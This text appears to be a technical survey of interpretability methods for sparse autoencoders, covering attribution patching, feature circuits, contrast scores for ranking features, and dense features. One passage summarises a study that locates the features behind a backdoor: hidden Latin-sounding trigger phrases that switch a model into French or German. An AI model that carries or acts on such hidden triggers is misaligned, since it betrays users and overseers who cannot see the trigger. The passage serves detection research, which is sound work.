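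Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, is another source of error. When the model puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change in the model's activity hardly shifts that attention, so the gradient is close to zero. A larger change, such as removing a feature, might redirect the attention altogether. *AtP* (2024), short for attribution patching, identifies this as one reason important components receive low scores. It proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that.

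Attribution can be very inaccurate for larger parts of a model. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) swapped the names in 100 prompts and measured how each part of the model affected the answer. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.006), while their own method, also called RelP, had a correlation of 0.956. RelP treats some quantities, including the attention weights, as constants in the backward pass, and it needs only one such pass. Replacing the whole output of an MLP is usually a much bigger change than removing one feature, so these numbers probably exaggerate the problem for feature search. On SAE features in Pythia-70M, RelP performed about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps.

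However, RelP may not help much with the most common dictionaries, which are trained on the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients on the Llama Scope SAEs. RelP was slightly better for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for residual-stream SAEs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the curvature of the output, meaning how fast its slope changes, to estimate which scores to distrust before running any ablations. They divide the estimated curvature error by the size of the attribution. A ratio far below one suggests the score is sound, while a ratio near one means the error could be as large as the score. Calculating the curvature for one component takes about three times the compute of a backward pass and also yields a corrected score. A multi-step version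 reduced errors by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the method on parts of the model such as attention heads, not on SAE features.

SAEs add a complication of their own, but only when researchers trace how one feature affects another. Ablating a feature subtracts a fixed vector from the model's activity, and the same SAE's encoder doesn't run again afterwards, but an SAE at the next layer has to select its active features again. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that zeroing one feature changed which features a TopK SAE selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Standard attribution assumes that this selection stays the same. Repeating the selection with the predicted values cut the typical error for one pair of SAEs from 74% of the true change to 12%, but it made predictions of the model's actual output worse on the one task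 Li tested. Researchers who only want to know which features affected the answer therefore have little reason to adopt this correction.

### Sparse feature circuits

A list of influential features doesn't show how they work together. Marks and colleagues extended attribution to connections between features, and call the result a *sparse feature circuit*. They build one as follows:

1. They place SAEs throughout the model, on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. They treat each feature as a step in the model's computation, along with each SAE's error, the part of the activity it fails to rebuild.
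2. They score every feature and error by its estimated effect on the output, using integrated gradients, and keep those whose absolute score exceeds a threshold.
3. They estimate the effect of each remaining feature on the output by way of each later one, and keep the strongest connections.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests this kind of ranking on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose "does" over "do", despite the plural noun in between. To check a circuit, the paper sets everything outside it to its average value and measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of that preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half.

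Removing the reconstruction errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, so the features don't capture everything that drives the answer. Including the errors in the ranking at least shows how much is missing.

Later work also casts doubt on the comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues measured neurons at the output of each MLP. Arora and colleagues measured them one step earlier, inside the MLP, scored them with RelP, and found that about 200 neurons reproduced the agreement behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly. Attribution works on any set of directions, and this result weakens the case that it needs SAE features to produce a short list.

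Features are still easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. The 30 features with the largest estimated effects on verb agreement averaged 62.3, and the top 30 for a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies averaged 81.5.

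The researchers then used the list of influential features to repair the profession classifier. They had trained it on biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time. A person read through the influential features and picked out those irrelevant to the task, such as ones that fire on gendered pronouns and names. Switching these features off raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered agreement with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier's final step on the same biased data, with those features still off, raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

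## Ranking features by the difference between sets of prompts

Attribution requires an output to explain, but many properties that researchers look for don't correspond to a specific output. For example, a deceptive answer may contain no single token that makes it deceptive. Researchers can often more easily collect texts that have the property (*positive prompts*) and texts that lack it (*negative prompts*), then rank features by how differently they activate on the two sets.

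Taking the difference removes what the two sets of prompts share. Features for grammar or chat formatting therefore rank low even if they fire strongly, and nobody has to read their labels to exclude them. The *Qwen-Scope* paper describes this method as one of the two main ways to find features for steering. The other is to label the dictionary's features automatically and search the labels.

One can also subtract the model's raw activity on one set from its activity on the other, without an SAE, which gives a single direction instead of a list of features. Templeton and colleagues tried this in a few cases, with the same examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of the directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with the direction did not have the expected effect, even where steering with the feature did. They caution that these results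 may only hold when there are few examples.

### Filtering by yes or no

Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts because the strongest features on one prompt often reflected its syntax, punctuation or wording. They kept features that were active on every positive prompt and, in many searches, dropped any that were also active on a negative one. A handful of prompts was usually enough. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. Varied positive prompts remove many irrelevant features, since a feature for a particular word is dropped if any prompt lacks that word. The negative prompts remove features for other things the positive prompts have in common besides the concept.

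Negative prompts were especially important for images, because some features fired strongly on many images regardless of content. Templeton and colleagues took an image of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed every feature that was also active on an image of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining feature was the bridge feature. The next two fire on descriptions of places and things in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers, and the fourth fires on descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. One unrelated image was enough because the unwanted features didn't depend on what an image showed.

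They also used the filter to study how Claude 3 Sonnet represents itself. The positive prompts were four questions, such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and the negative prompt asked about the weather in the same chat format. The strongest features that passed included ones for:

- saying "I'm fine" without meaning it
- ghosts, souls and angels
- an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
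- being trapped or confined
- fictional characters who realise they are fictional
- employees doing service work

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model's picture of its assistant role draws on common tropes about AI. They warn that these features don't show that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. The model might, for instance, use features for emotions to tell a user that it has no emotions. The negative prompt also leaves other explanations open, because a question about the weather differs from "How are you doing?" in more than its subject. It doesn't ask about anyone's feelings or invite small talk, so the "I'm fine" feature might also have passed the filter if the user had asked about a neighbour. Adding a question such as "How is my neighbour doing?" to the negative prompts would test this.

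Researchers still use versions of this rule. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) looks for "consensus" features, which are active across a whole batch of examples, and then tests each one's decoder direction as a steering vector. This applies only the positive half of the filter, so generic features can pass, and the steering test has to remove them.

The full filter can be too strict. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) compares features on several classes of philosophical prompts, using a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. Two candidate features for coherent statements and two for contradictions fired on nearly every prompt and differed between classes only in how strongly they fired. The filter would drop all four because they fire on negative prompts. A candidate feature for paradoxes fired on 9% of the paradox prompts and on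 none of the others, so the filter would drop it for missing most of the positive prompts. The paper used the same small dataset to select and display these features, so some of the patterns may not hold on new prompts.

With few prompts, features can also pass by luck. Suppose that 500 features each fire on half of all prompts, regardless of the concept. With four positive and four negative prompts, each feature has a 1 in 256 chance of firing on all the positives and none of the negatives, so about two will pass. A feature that fires on 1% of prompts has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. Almost all the features that pass by luck are therefore ones that fire often, and each additional prompt roughly halves their number.

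### Scores that measure the size of the difference

A *contrast score* ranks features by how much they differ instead of passing or failing them. The simplest is the difference in mean activation. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* on a prompt, after combining its tokens by maximum or mean, the score is

$$D_i = \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}$$

where the bars are averages over the positive and negative prompts. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, use this as one of four standard ways to choose features for steering. It favours features with large activations, because a small relative change in a large number can exceed a large relative change in a small one.

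The second is the difference in firing frequency, which ignores strength:

$$F_i = p_i^{+} - p_i^{-}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of cases in which the feature fires. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) counts each token as a case, while *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first takes the feature's maximum activation over each prompt and so counts each prompt as a case. This choice can reverse a ranking. For example, one feature might fire on a single token of every 100-token positive prompt and never on a negative one, while another fires on 30% of the tokens in every positive prompt and 20% in every negative one. Counting tokens gives the first feature a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 0.10, while counting prompts gives them scores of 1 and 0.

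A third method, which Liu and colleagues call STA, keeps only the features that both of these rankings select, so a feature has to differ in both strength and frequency.

None of these scores considers how much a feature varies within each set. *Cohen's d* does, by dividing the difference in means by a typical spread. Ma and colleagues use it as their main score, and take the 100 highest-scoring features as candidates:

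$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)(s_i^{+})^2 + (n_--1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

Here *s*ᵢ⁺ and *s*ᵢ⁻ are the standard deviations of the feature's activations within each set, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of prompts. Doubling all of a feature's activations leaves *d* unchanged, so a feature doesn't rank higher just because its activations are on a larger scale. But a feature with tiny, very steady activations can get an enormous score, particularly when there are few prompts.

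Ma and colleagues check their results with two other scores. One is the ratio of the two firing frequencies. The other is *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive prompt activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the feature doesn't separate the sets, and 1 means every positive prompt scores above every negative one. Because ROC-AUC uses only the order of the activations, a single extreme value has little effect on it.

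*Mutual information* measures how much one learns about which set a text came from by seeing whether the feature fired. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, gives a formula for the case where both sets are equally likely:

$$I_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_i^{+}+p_i^{-}}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_i^{+}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_i^{-})$$

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*. A feature that fires on all positive prompts and no negative ones provides one bit, which is enough to tell which set a prompt came from. Mutual information favours features that fire on only one set more than the frequency difference does. The paradox feature fired on 9% of one class and 0% of the others, which gives about 0.047 bits if the two sets are equally likely. A feature that fires on 50% of one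 set and 41% of the other has the same frequency difference but provides only 0.006 bits. SpARE, a related method that Liu and colleagues also use, replaces the two sets of prompts with the behaviour the model showed.

Morise also uses a *variance-scaled difference* from earlier work, called SDCV, as a baseline:

$$V_i = \frac{\left|\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}\right|}{(s_i^{+})^2 + (s_i^{-})^2}$$

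This score resembles Cohen's *d*, but it divides by variances rather than a standard deviation. If all of a feature's activations double, the numerator doubles and the denominator quadruples, so the score halves. The score is therefore biased towards weakly firing features, the opposite of the bias in the mean difference. Like mutual information, it also ignores the sign of the difference, so features that activate more on the negative set can rank at the top. A researcher who wants only features of the concept has to check which set each feature activates more on.

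These scores treat each feature separately. A linear classifier instead predicts which set a prompt belongs to from a weighted sum of all the features, with all the weights fitted together. Templeton and colleagues used one on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, and found a feature that fires on security vulnerabilities. It also fires on images of people bypassing security measures. When they set it to five times its maximum observed activation, the model wrote a C program that allocated too little memory for a string and never freed it. When two features carry the same information, a classifier may give most of the weight to one of them, so a low weight doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

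### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has four positive and four negative prompts, and three features stand out. One activates depending on a token's position in the text. Another fires on a cue, a word that happens to appear in all the positive prompts. The third fires on the concept itself.

| | Positional feature | Cue feature | Concept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on positive prompts | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
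| Activations on negative prompts | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Difference in mean activation | **5** | 4.5 | 3 |
| Difference in firing frequency | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.39 | **11.0** | 5.2 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.625 | **1** | **1** |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| Variance-scaled difference | 0.015 | **13.5** | 4.5 |

The mean difference ranks the positional feature first, although the feature fires on every prompt and its two sets of activations overlap almost completely. A gap of 5 could arise just because the positive prompts are slightly longer. All the other scores rank the feature last, and the yes-or-no filter drops it. Using prompts of equal length would help prevent such a gap.

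At best, the concept feature ties for first with the cue feature. Cohen's *d* ranks the cue feature higher because it fires more strongly and more steadily. If the researcher keeps only features that are in the top two by both mean difference and frequency difference, the concept feature is dropped and only the cue feature remains. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the cue separates the sets perfectly.

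It helps to add a negative prompt that contains the cue without the concept. Suppose the cue feature fires on this prompt at 4.5 and the concept feature does not fire. The yes-or-no filter now drops the cue feature and keeps the concept feature. Cohen's *d* also ranks the concept feature higher, by 5.6 to 2.3. The mean difference still ranks the cue feature higher, by 3.6 to 3, because one prompt out of five has little effect on the average. With one more such prompt the two features would tie, and with two more the concept feature would rank higher.

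If one negative prompt contains the concept by mistake, however, the filter discards the feature the researcher wants, while scores based on averages fall only a little. A reasonable compromise is to rank by a graded score and then test the top features on a few prompts that contain likely cues. This requires guessing the cues, which is much harder with real text than in an example with three features.

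### Adding a second comparison set

*LLM Forensics* (2026) controls for cues that are easy to guess. It looks for the features behind a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger in a language model. The triggers are Latin-sounding phrases at the end of an English prompt, one for French and one for German. Comparing prompts with and without the trigger would find features for the trigger, but perhaps also features for French, translation, or following instructions in general. The paper therefore adds ordinary requests to translate English into the same language. A feature that fires on both these requests and the prompts with the trigger probably isn't specific to the trigger.

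It takes the activations on the trigger's last token as positive examples, and the tokens of the translation requests and of a third set of prompts as negative ones. It then ranks features by *precision*, the share of a feature's firings that fall on positive examples, and *recall*, the share of positive examples on which it fires. The main score, *F1*, combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

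For example, a feature for French that fires on all 100 triggers but also on 300 negative tokens has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. A feature that fires on 90 of the triggers and 10 negative tokens has an F1 of 0.9. Without the translation requests, the French feature might have fired on hardly any negative tokens and could have ranked first.

### Three pools of answers

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also used two comparison sets, but drew all three sets from the model's own answers. They were studying a habit of small chat models, which fall back on a narrow vocabulary when a user asks them open-ended questions about themselves. For Qwen3-1.7B, they proceeded as follows:

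1. They put 20 introspective prompts to the model, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. They collected 100 answers to each.
2. They looked for nouns that appeared in at least 25% of the introspective answers and at most 0.2% of the practical ones. Ten qualified. They kept eight, including "consciousness", "reality" and "emotion", and left out "nature" and "universe" as too generic.
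3. They sorted the answers into pools. Pool A held the 1,633 introspective answers with at least one of the eight nouns, pool B the 367 introspective answers with none, and pool C the 1,994 practical answers with none.
4. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers in each pool, using a Qwen-Scope dictionary of about 32,000 features at layer 20.

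The score is the average of two contrasts:

$$s_i = \frac{z_i^{AB} + z_i^{AC}}{2}$$

The comparison with pool C removes features that the model uses in any answer, but leaves everything that separates introspection from recipes. Pool B contains answers to the same kind of question, so the comparison with it focuses on the vocabulary. Each *z* is the feature's difference in mean activation between the two pools, standardized by subtracting the mean difference across all features and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts the two contrasts on the same scale, so the larger one doesn't dominate.

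This differs from Cohen's *d*, which divides by how much each feature varies between texts. Here every feature has the same divisor within a contrast, so a feature is not ranked lower for varying widely between texts. Averaging also lets a very high value on one contrast make up for a low one on the other. A feature with *z*-values of 10 and 0 scores 5 and ranks above a feature with 4 and 4, although only the second distinguishes pool A from both other pools.

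The top-ranked feature, labeled "philosophy of mind", had a raw difference of 11.87 between pools A and C. The feature with the largest raw difference, 31.55, ranked only 15th.

To check whether the ranking depended on which answers happened to be in the sample, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a *bootstrap*. They drew new pools of the same size from the originals 500 times, allowing repeats, and reranked the features each time. The 12 features they highlight were in the top 50 every time. The philosophy feature stayed at rank 1 or 2 in at least 95% of the draws, while a feature labeled "wonder/cosmos" ranged from 3rd to 22nd, so the exact order below the top means little.

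They also ran a *permutation test* to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They shuffled the answers among the pools 200 times and recorded the largest difference between A and C each time. It averaged 1.43, and no shuffle came close to the real value of 31.55. This rules out chance, but the test was easy to pass, since answers about consciousness obviously differ from tomato soup recipes and any feature for cooking or numbered lists would show that. The bootstrap can't show whether other questions would produce the same ranking, because it resampled answers to the same 40 prompts.

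Steering provided a stronger test and showed that the feature found by the contrast could control the habit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 1,000 times the philosophy feature's unit direction, which is about two-thirds of the typical length of the model's activity vector on their prompts. The share of introspective answers with the characteristic vocabulary (the eight nouns plus "mind") fell from 93% to 9%. On eight questions they had not used to choose the nouns, it fell from an average of 65% to zero. Adding the same amount put the original eight nouns into 53–73% of the answers about recipes, car engines and flat tyres, though that text was very repetitive.

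The results for the "AI self-disclaimer" feature were harder to interpret. If the label described its effect, amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", the disclaimer rate instead fell in both directions:

| Multiple of the feature's direction | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

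The contemplative voice appeared at +500, but only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a moderate amount of a feature with a similar label lowered the disclaimer rate from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6% to 100%. This evidence is cleaner because about 89% of the steered answers were free of heavy repetition.

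The original label may also have been a poor description of the texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the Qwen feature's four strongest examples from pool A to two separate instances of Claude Opus 4.7 without saying where they came from. Both described introspective self-reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of the texts opened with one. All four examples were answers to introspective questions, so they couldn't show what the feature does elsewhere. This problem is likely when a feature is labelled from the same pool used to select it, and examples from general text would be a better basis for the label.

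Steering several features at once had an effect that was unexpected given the ranking. Subtracting the philosophy, disclaimer and wonder features together, each at a strength of 500, kept the structure of some recipes and repair instructions but replaced the ingredients and parts with invented codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers. Subtracting any one of the three at that strength left practical answers intact. Subtracting five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on practical answers but not specific to pool A, never produced the codes in 360 answers. The philosophy, disclaimer and wonder features were selected for firing more on introspective answers, and the result doesn't show that the model normally uses them to write recipes, because this kind of steering subtracts a feature's direction even where the feature is inactive.

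The method also needs enough text in each pool. Gemma 2 2B used its characteristic vocabulary in 1,953 of its 2,000 introspective answers, which left 47 for pool B. Half of each Gemma feature's score therefore comes from a comparison with those 47 texts, and the bootstrap covered only Qwen.

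## Features that fire almost everywhere: errors or real signals?

Dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on nearly half, turn up in searches on almost any text. Training pushes an SAE towards rarely active features, so dense ones look like a flaw in the method. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), two researchers write that they had often assumed dense features were noise. Hiding them loses nothing if they are noise, but if they track something the model represents on most tokens, a dictionary without them is missing part of the model's activity.

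### The densest features in GPT-2 Small

In 2024, Gao and colleagues examined the densest features of various SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The same few kept appearing, although the SAEs differed in size and other settings:

| Feature | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Fires more and more later in the text | about 40% |
| Fires more towards the start, but not on the first token | about 35% |
| Fires most strongly on the first token | about 30% |
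| Fires most strongly on repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess moves | about 20% |

The texts were 64 tokens long, so a feature that fired only on the first token would have a density of 1.6%. The actual first-token feature also fired on many later tokens, but much more weakly and with no recognisable pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect interference, meaning that the vectors of those tokens happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction. Similarly, the repetition feature's strongest activations made sense, but randomly chosen ones looked unrelated to repetition.

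The ten densest features often included two with nearly opposite decoder directions. The first-token feature and the repetition feature each always seemed to belong to such a pair, and the less dense feature in each pair never seemed interpretable. Gao and colleagues guessed that these pairs resulted from failed optimisation, with one feature cancelling unwanted activations of the other. They did not extend this guess to the features that track position.

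The training settings can also produce dense features. Gao and colleagues let 512 features fire on each token in an SAE trained on a model whose vectors have only 768 entries. The SAE learned many dense features that were noticeably harder to interpret. With that many features per token, an SAE can rebuild the activity from the same few hundred directions every time, so training does little to make it learn features that fire rarely.

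### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense features mostly reflect the language model. They tested this on layer 25, the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B:

1. They took the decoder directions of an SAE's dense features.
2. They removed from the model's activity everything that lies along these directions or any combination of them. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).
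3. They trained a new SAE on what remained.
4. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the directions of an equal number of features that were not dense.

The SAE from step 3 learned almost no dense features, while the comparison SAE still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps.

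If training made features dense regardless of the data, new dense features should have replaced the old ones. The experiment therefore shows that dense features come from particular directions in the model's activity. It doesn't show that the model uses those directions, or that each dense feature matches a single signal. It also covers only one layer, and the last two layers of this model have more dense features than the middle layers.

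### Why dense features come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues also measured how common opposite pairs are. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Their *antipodality score* for feature *i* is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i, \mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_j\right)\cdot\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

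where **w** is a feature's encoder vector and **d** its decoder direction. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two near-identical features would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The trend held in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, and for both TopK and JumpReLU.

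A simple explanation is that SAE activations can't be negative, so a signal that varies in both directions around a typical value needs one feature for high values and another for low ones. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that such a pair can be the best possible solution for a one-dimensional signal when the SAE is trained with a penalty on the size of its activations.

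Suppose the signal takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on five tokens. An SAE could set its constant vector to represent 0 and use one feature for the rest, with activations that add up to 20. If the constant represents 4 instead, one feature covers 6 and 8 with activations of 2 and 4, and an opposite feature covers 2 and 0 with activations of 2 and 4. These activations add up to 12, so the penalty is smaller.

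The best constant for a signal is its median. For the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8, the best solution is therefore a constant of 0 and a single feature that fires once. When the penalty is weak, a signal that is at its minimum on more than half of tokens gets one feature, and any other signal gets two. Neither feature in a pair can then fire on more than half of tokens, which fits the densities of 10–50% that Sun and colleagues report.

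The proof doesn't apply directly to the dictionaries in which researchers found the pairs, because TopK and JumpReLU limit how many features fire, not how strongly. Still, it shows that a pair isn't necessarily a sign of failed optimisation. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop abstract, reports that most dense features have an opposite partner with which they never fire. This is a more direct problem for the idea that the features cancel each other, because both would have to fire on the same token.

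Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear under a rule that allows negative activations, as expected if the ban on them causes the pairs. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes one such rule, which keeps the activations furthest from zero whatever their sign, so one feature can represent two opposing concepts. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its method needed half as many features as a standard SAE in a simulation with pairs of opposite concepts.

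It is less clear that these dictionaries are better overall. *AbsTopK* reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU across four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that AbsTopK reconstructs Pythia-160M's activity less accurately than TopK, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict.

### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues then tried to work out what the dense features represent. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 features from the first Gemma Scope suite, which covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and sorted the features with automatic tests:

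| Class | What the features follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | a main idea of the current text | over 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | activity with little direct effect on the logits | over 20% of the encoder vector's length lies in the ten directions with the least effect |
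| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | ROC-AUC above 0.75 |
| PCA | the direction in which activity varies most | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect. A few features passed two tests. More importantly, the six classes explain less than half of the dense features, and the researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rare features.

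### Features that follow position

To find positional features, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. At every token, they measured how far the activity extended along a feature's decoder direction. They compared this with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the text, using *Spearman's rank correlation*. This measure replaces each value with its rank. If there are no ties, it is

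$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k r_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *r*ₖ is the difference between the two ranks of token *k*. Suppose that five tokens at distances 1 to 5 have values of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9. The ranks of the values are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so two tokens are off by one place each and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A correlation of 1 means the value always rises with distance, and −1 means it always falls.

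Features that track sentences or paragraphs are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. One layer-5 feature fires at the start of sentences, particularly strongly when the sentence introduces a topic. Another fires at the start of paragraphs. It didn't fire when the researchers added newlines just for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character.

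A model has reason to track position on every token. For example, it can't predict a full stop well without some idea of how long the sentence already is. However, 0.4 is a modest correlation. Its square is 0.16, so that distance explains only about 16% of the variation in a feature near the cutoff. The test also includes values too low to make the feature fire, so the activations that a search returns may follow position less closely. Because full stops and newlines often occur together, the test can't always tell a sentence feature from a paragraph feature.

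A positional feature doesn't have to be dense. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that fire on a particular position in a list, whether the items are numbers, first names or Greek letters. These features don't fire on the first line of the prompt, probably because the text isn't recognizable as a series of lists until the second. If lists made up 5% of all text, and a tenth of their tokens belonged to the third item, a feature for third items would have a density of only 0.5%.

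Such a feature is also generic, because it fires whatever the list is about. The three properties overlap but are not the same:

| Feature | Dense | Generic | Positional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later in the text (GPT-2 Small) | yes | yes | yes |
| Repetition (GPT-2 Small) | yes | yes | no |
| Third item in a list | no | yes | yes |
| Question marks | no | yes | no |
| Golden Gate Bridge | no | no | no |

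A filter for density alone would therefore miss many generic and positional features.

### Features whose meaning seems to change with the text

In the middle layers, some dense features fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Sun and colleagues noticed that these stretches have a clear subject within one text, but that the subject changes from text to text. In one text, feature 7541 at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite, feature 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

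A language model that labelled feature 7541 from five passages of the same text gave specific answers, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or a particular series of books. When the five passages came from different texts, the labels were vague, such as lists of related items. Sun and colleagues suggest that the features work like registers, or temporary storage slots, that mark which of the current text's main ideas is active. They call these features "context-binding" and tested the idea by steering:

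1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of an opposite pair fired.
2. The model continued the text without steering. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was closer to one feature's phrases or the other's, or unclear.
3. The researchers repeated this while steering towards each feature in turn. They first removed whatever activity already lay along the pair's directions, then added the chosen direction at twice the strength it had reached in that text.
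4. They counted how often the judgement changed from step 2, and what share of these changes went in the direction of steering.

For the pair 15275 and 11449 at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went the right way. If steering had no effect on the subject, roughly half would go the right way. Sun and colleagues show only pairs with at least 40 changes. If each change were independent, a pair with 40 changes would reach 75% by chance about once in a thousand tries.

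The judge then compared the continuations with phrases from other texts. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. One would expect this rise if the features stand for different things in different texts.

This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a continuation about a casino will look more like other passages about that casino than like passages about healthcare. If feature 7541 had a fixed but very abstract meaning, the judge might fail to recognise it across texts, and the results could look much the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out. Either way, a label drawn from a context-binding feature's strongest examples is unlikely to describe what the feature does in a new text.

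### Grammar, letters and confidence

The evidence for the remaining classes varies. Sun and colleagues tested the meaningful-word features on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, English texts with each word's part of speech marked. Single categories, such as verbs, were poor predictors of when the features fired. A combined category of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers, which still leaves many activations unexplained.

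Alphabet features have a clearer pattern, since each promotes or suppresses tokens that begin with the same character. Layer 25 has 114 of them, and 21 are dense, making up about a fifth of the layer's dense features. One of these dense features fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Narrower features cover combinations such as "br" and fire on only 0.6% of tokens. Because alphabet features concern the next token and not the current one, the text on which they fire may show no pattern.

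Nullspace features are even harder to recognise from text. A feature belongs to this group if more than a fifth of its encoder vector's length lies in ten directions that hardly affect any logit directly. At layer 25, 40% of dense features meet this condition, compared with only 0.4% of all features. Removing the activity along some of these features' decoder directions changed the model's certainty about the next token far more than removing random features did.

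The likely mechanism is that the model rescales its final vector to a standard length before computing logits. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3 and a nullspace part at right angles to it has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. If 5 is the standard length, rescaling changes nothing. Without the nullspace part, rescaling would stretch the first part from 3 to 5, which would widen the gaps between logits and make the model more certain. When Sun and colleagues kept the scaling fixed, removing the most influential pair had a substantially smaller effect, as this explanation predicts. Other nullspace features had almost no effect on certainty, so their purpose remains unknown.

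Anthropic's researchers found a similar mix in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which predicts the output of the model's MLPs instead of rebuilding the residual stream. They had plausible interpretations for six of its ten densest features, including ones for content words, newlines and commas. They were surprised to find dense features, because they would have expected such a large transcoder to split them into rarer ones. They found no opposite pairs, but there is no particular reason to expect any, because a transcoder's features describe changes to the model's activity.

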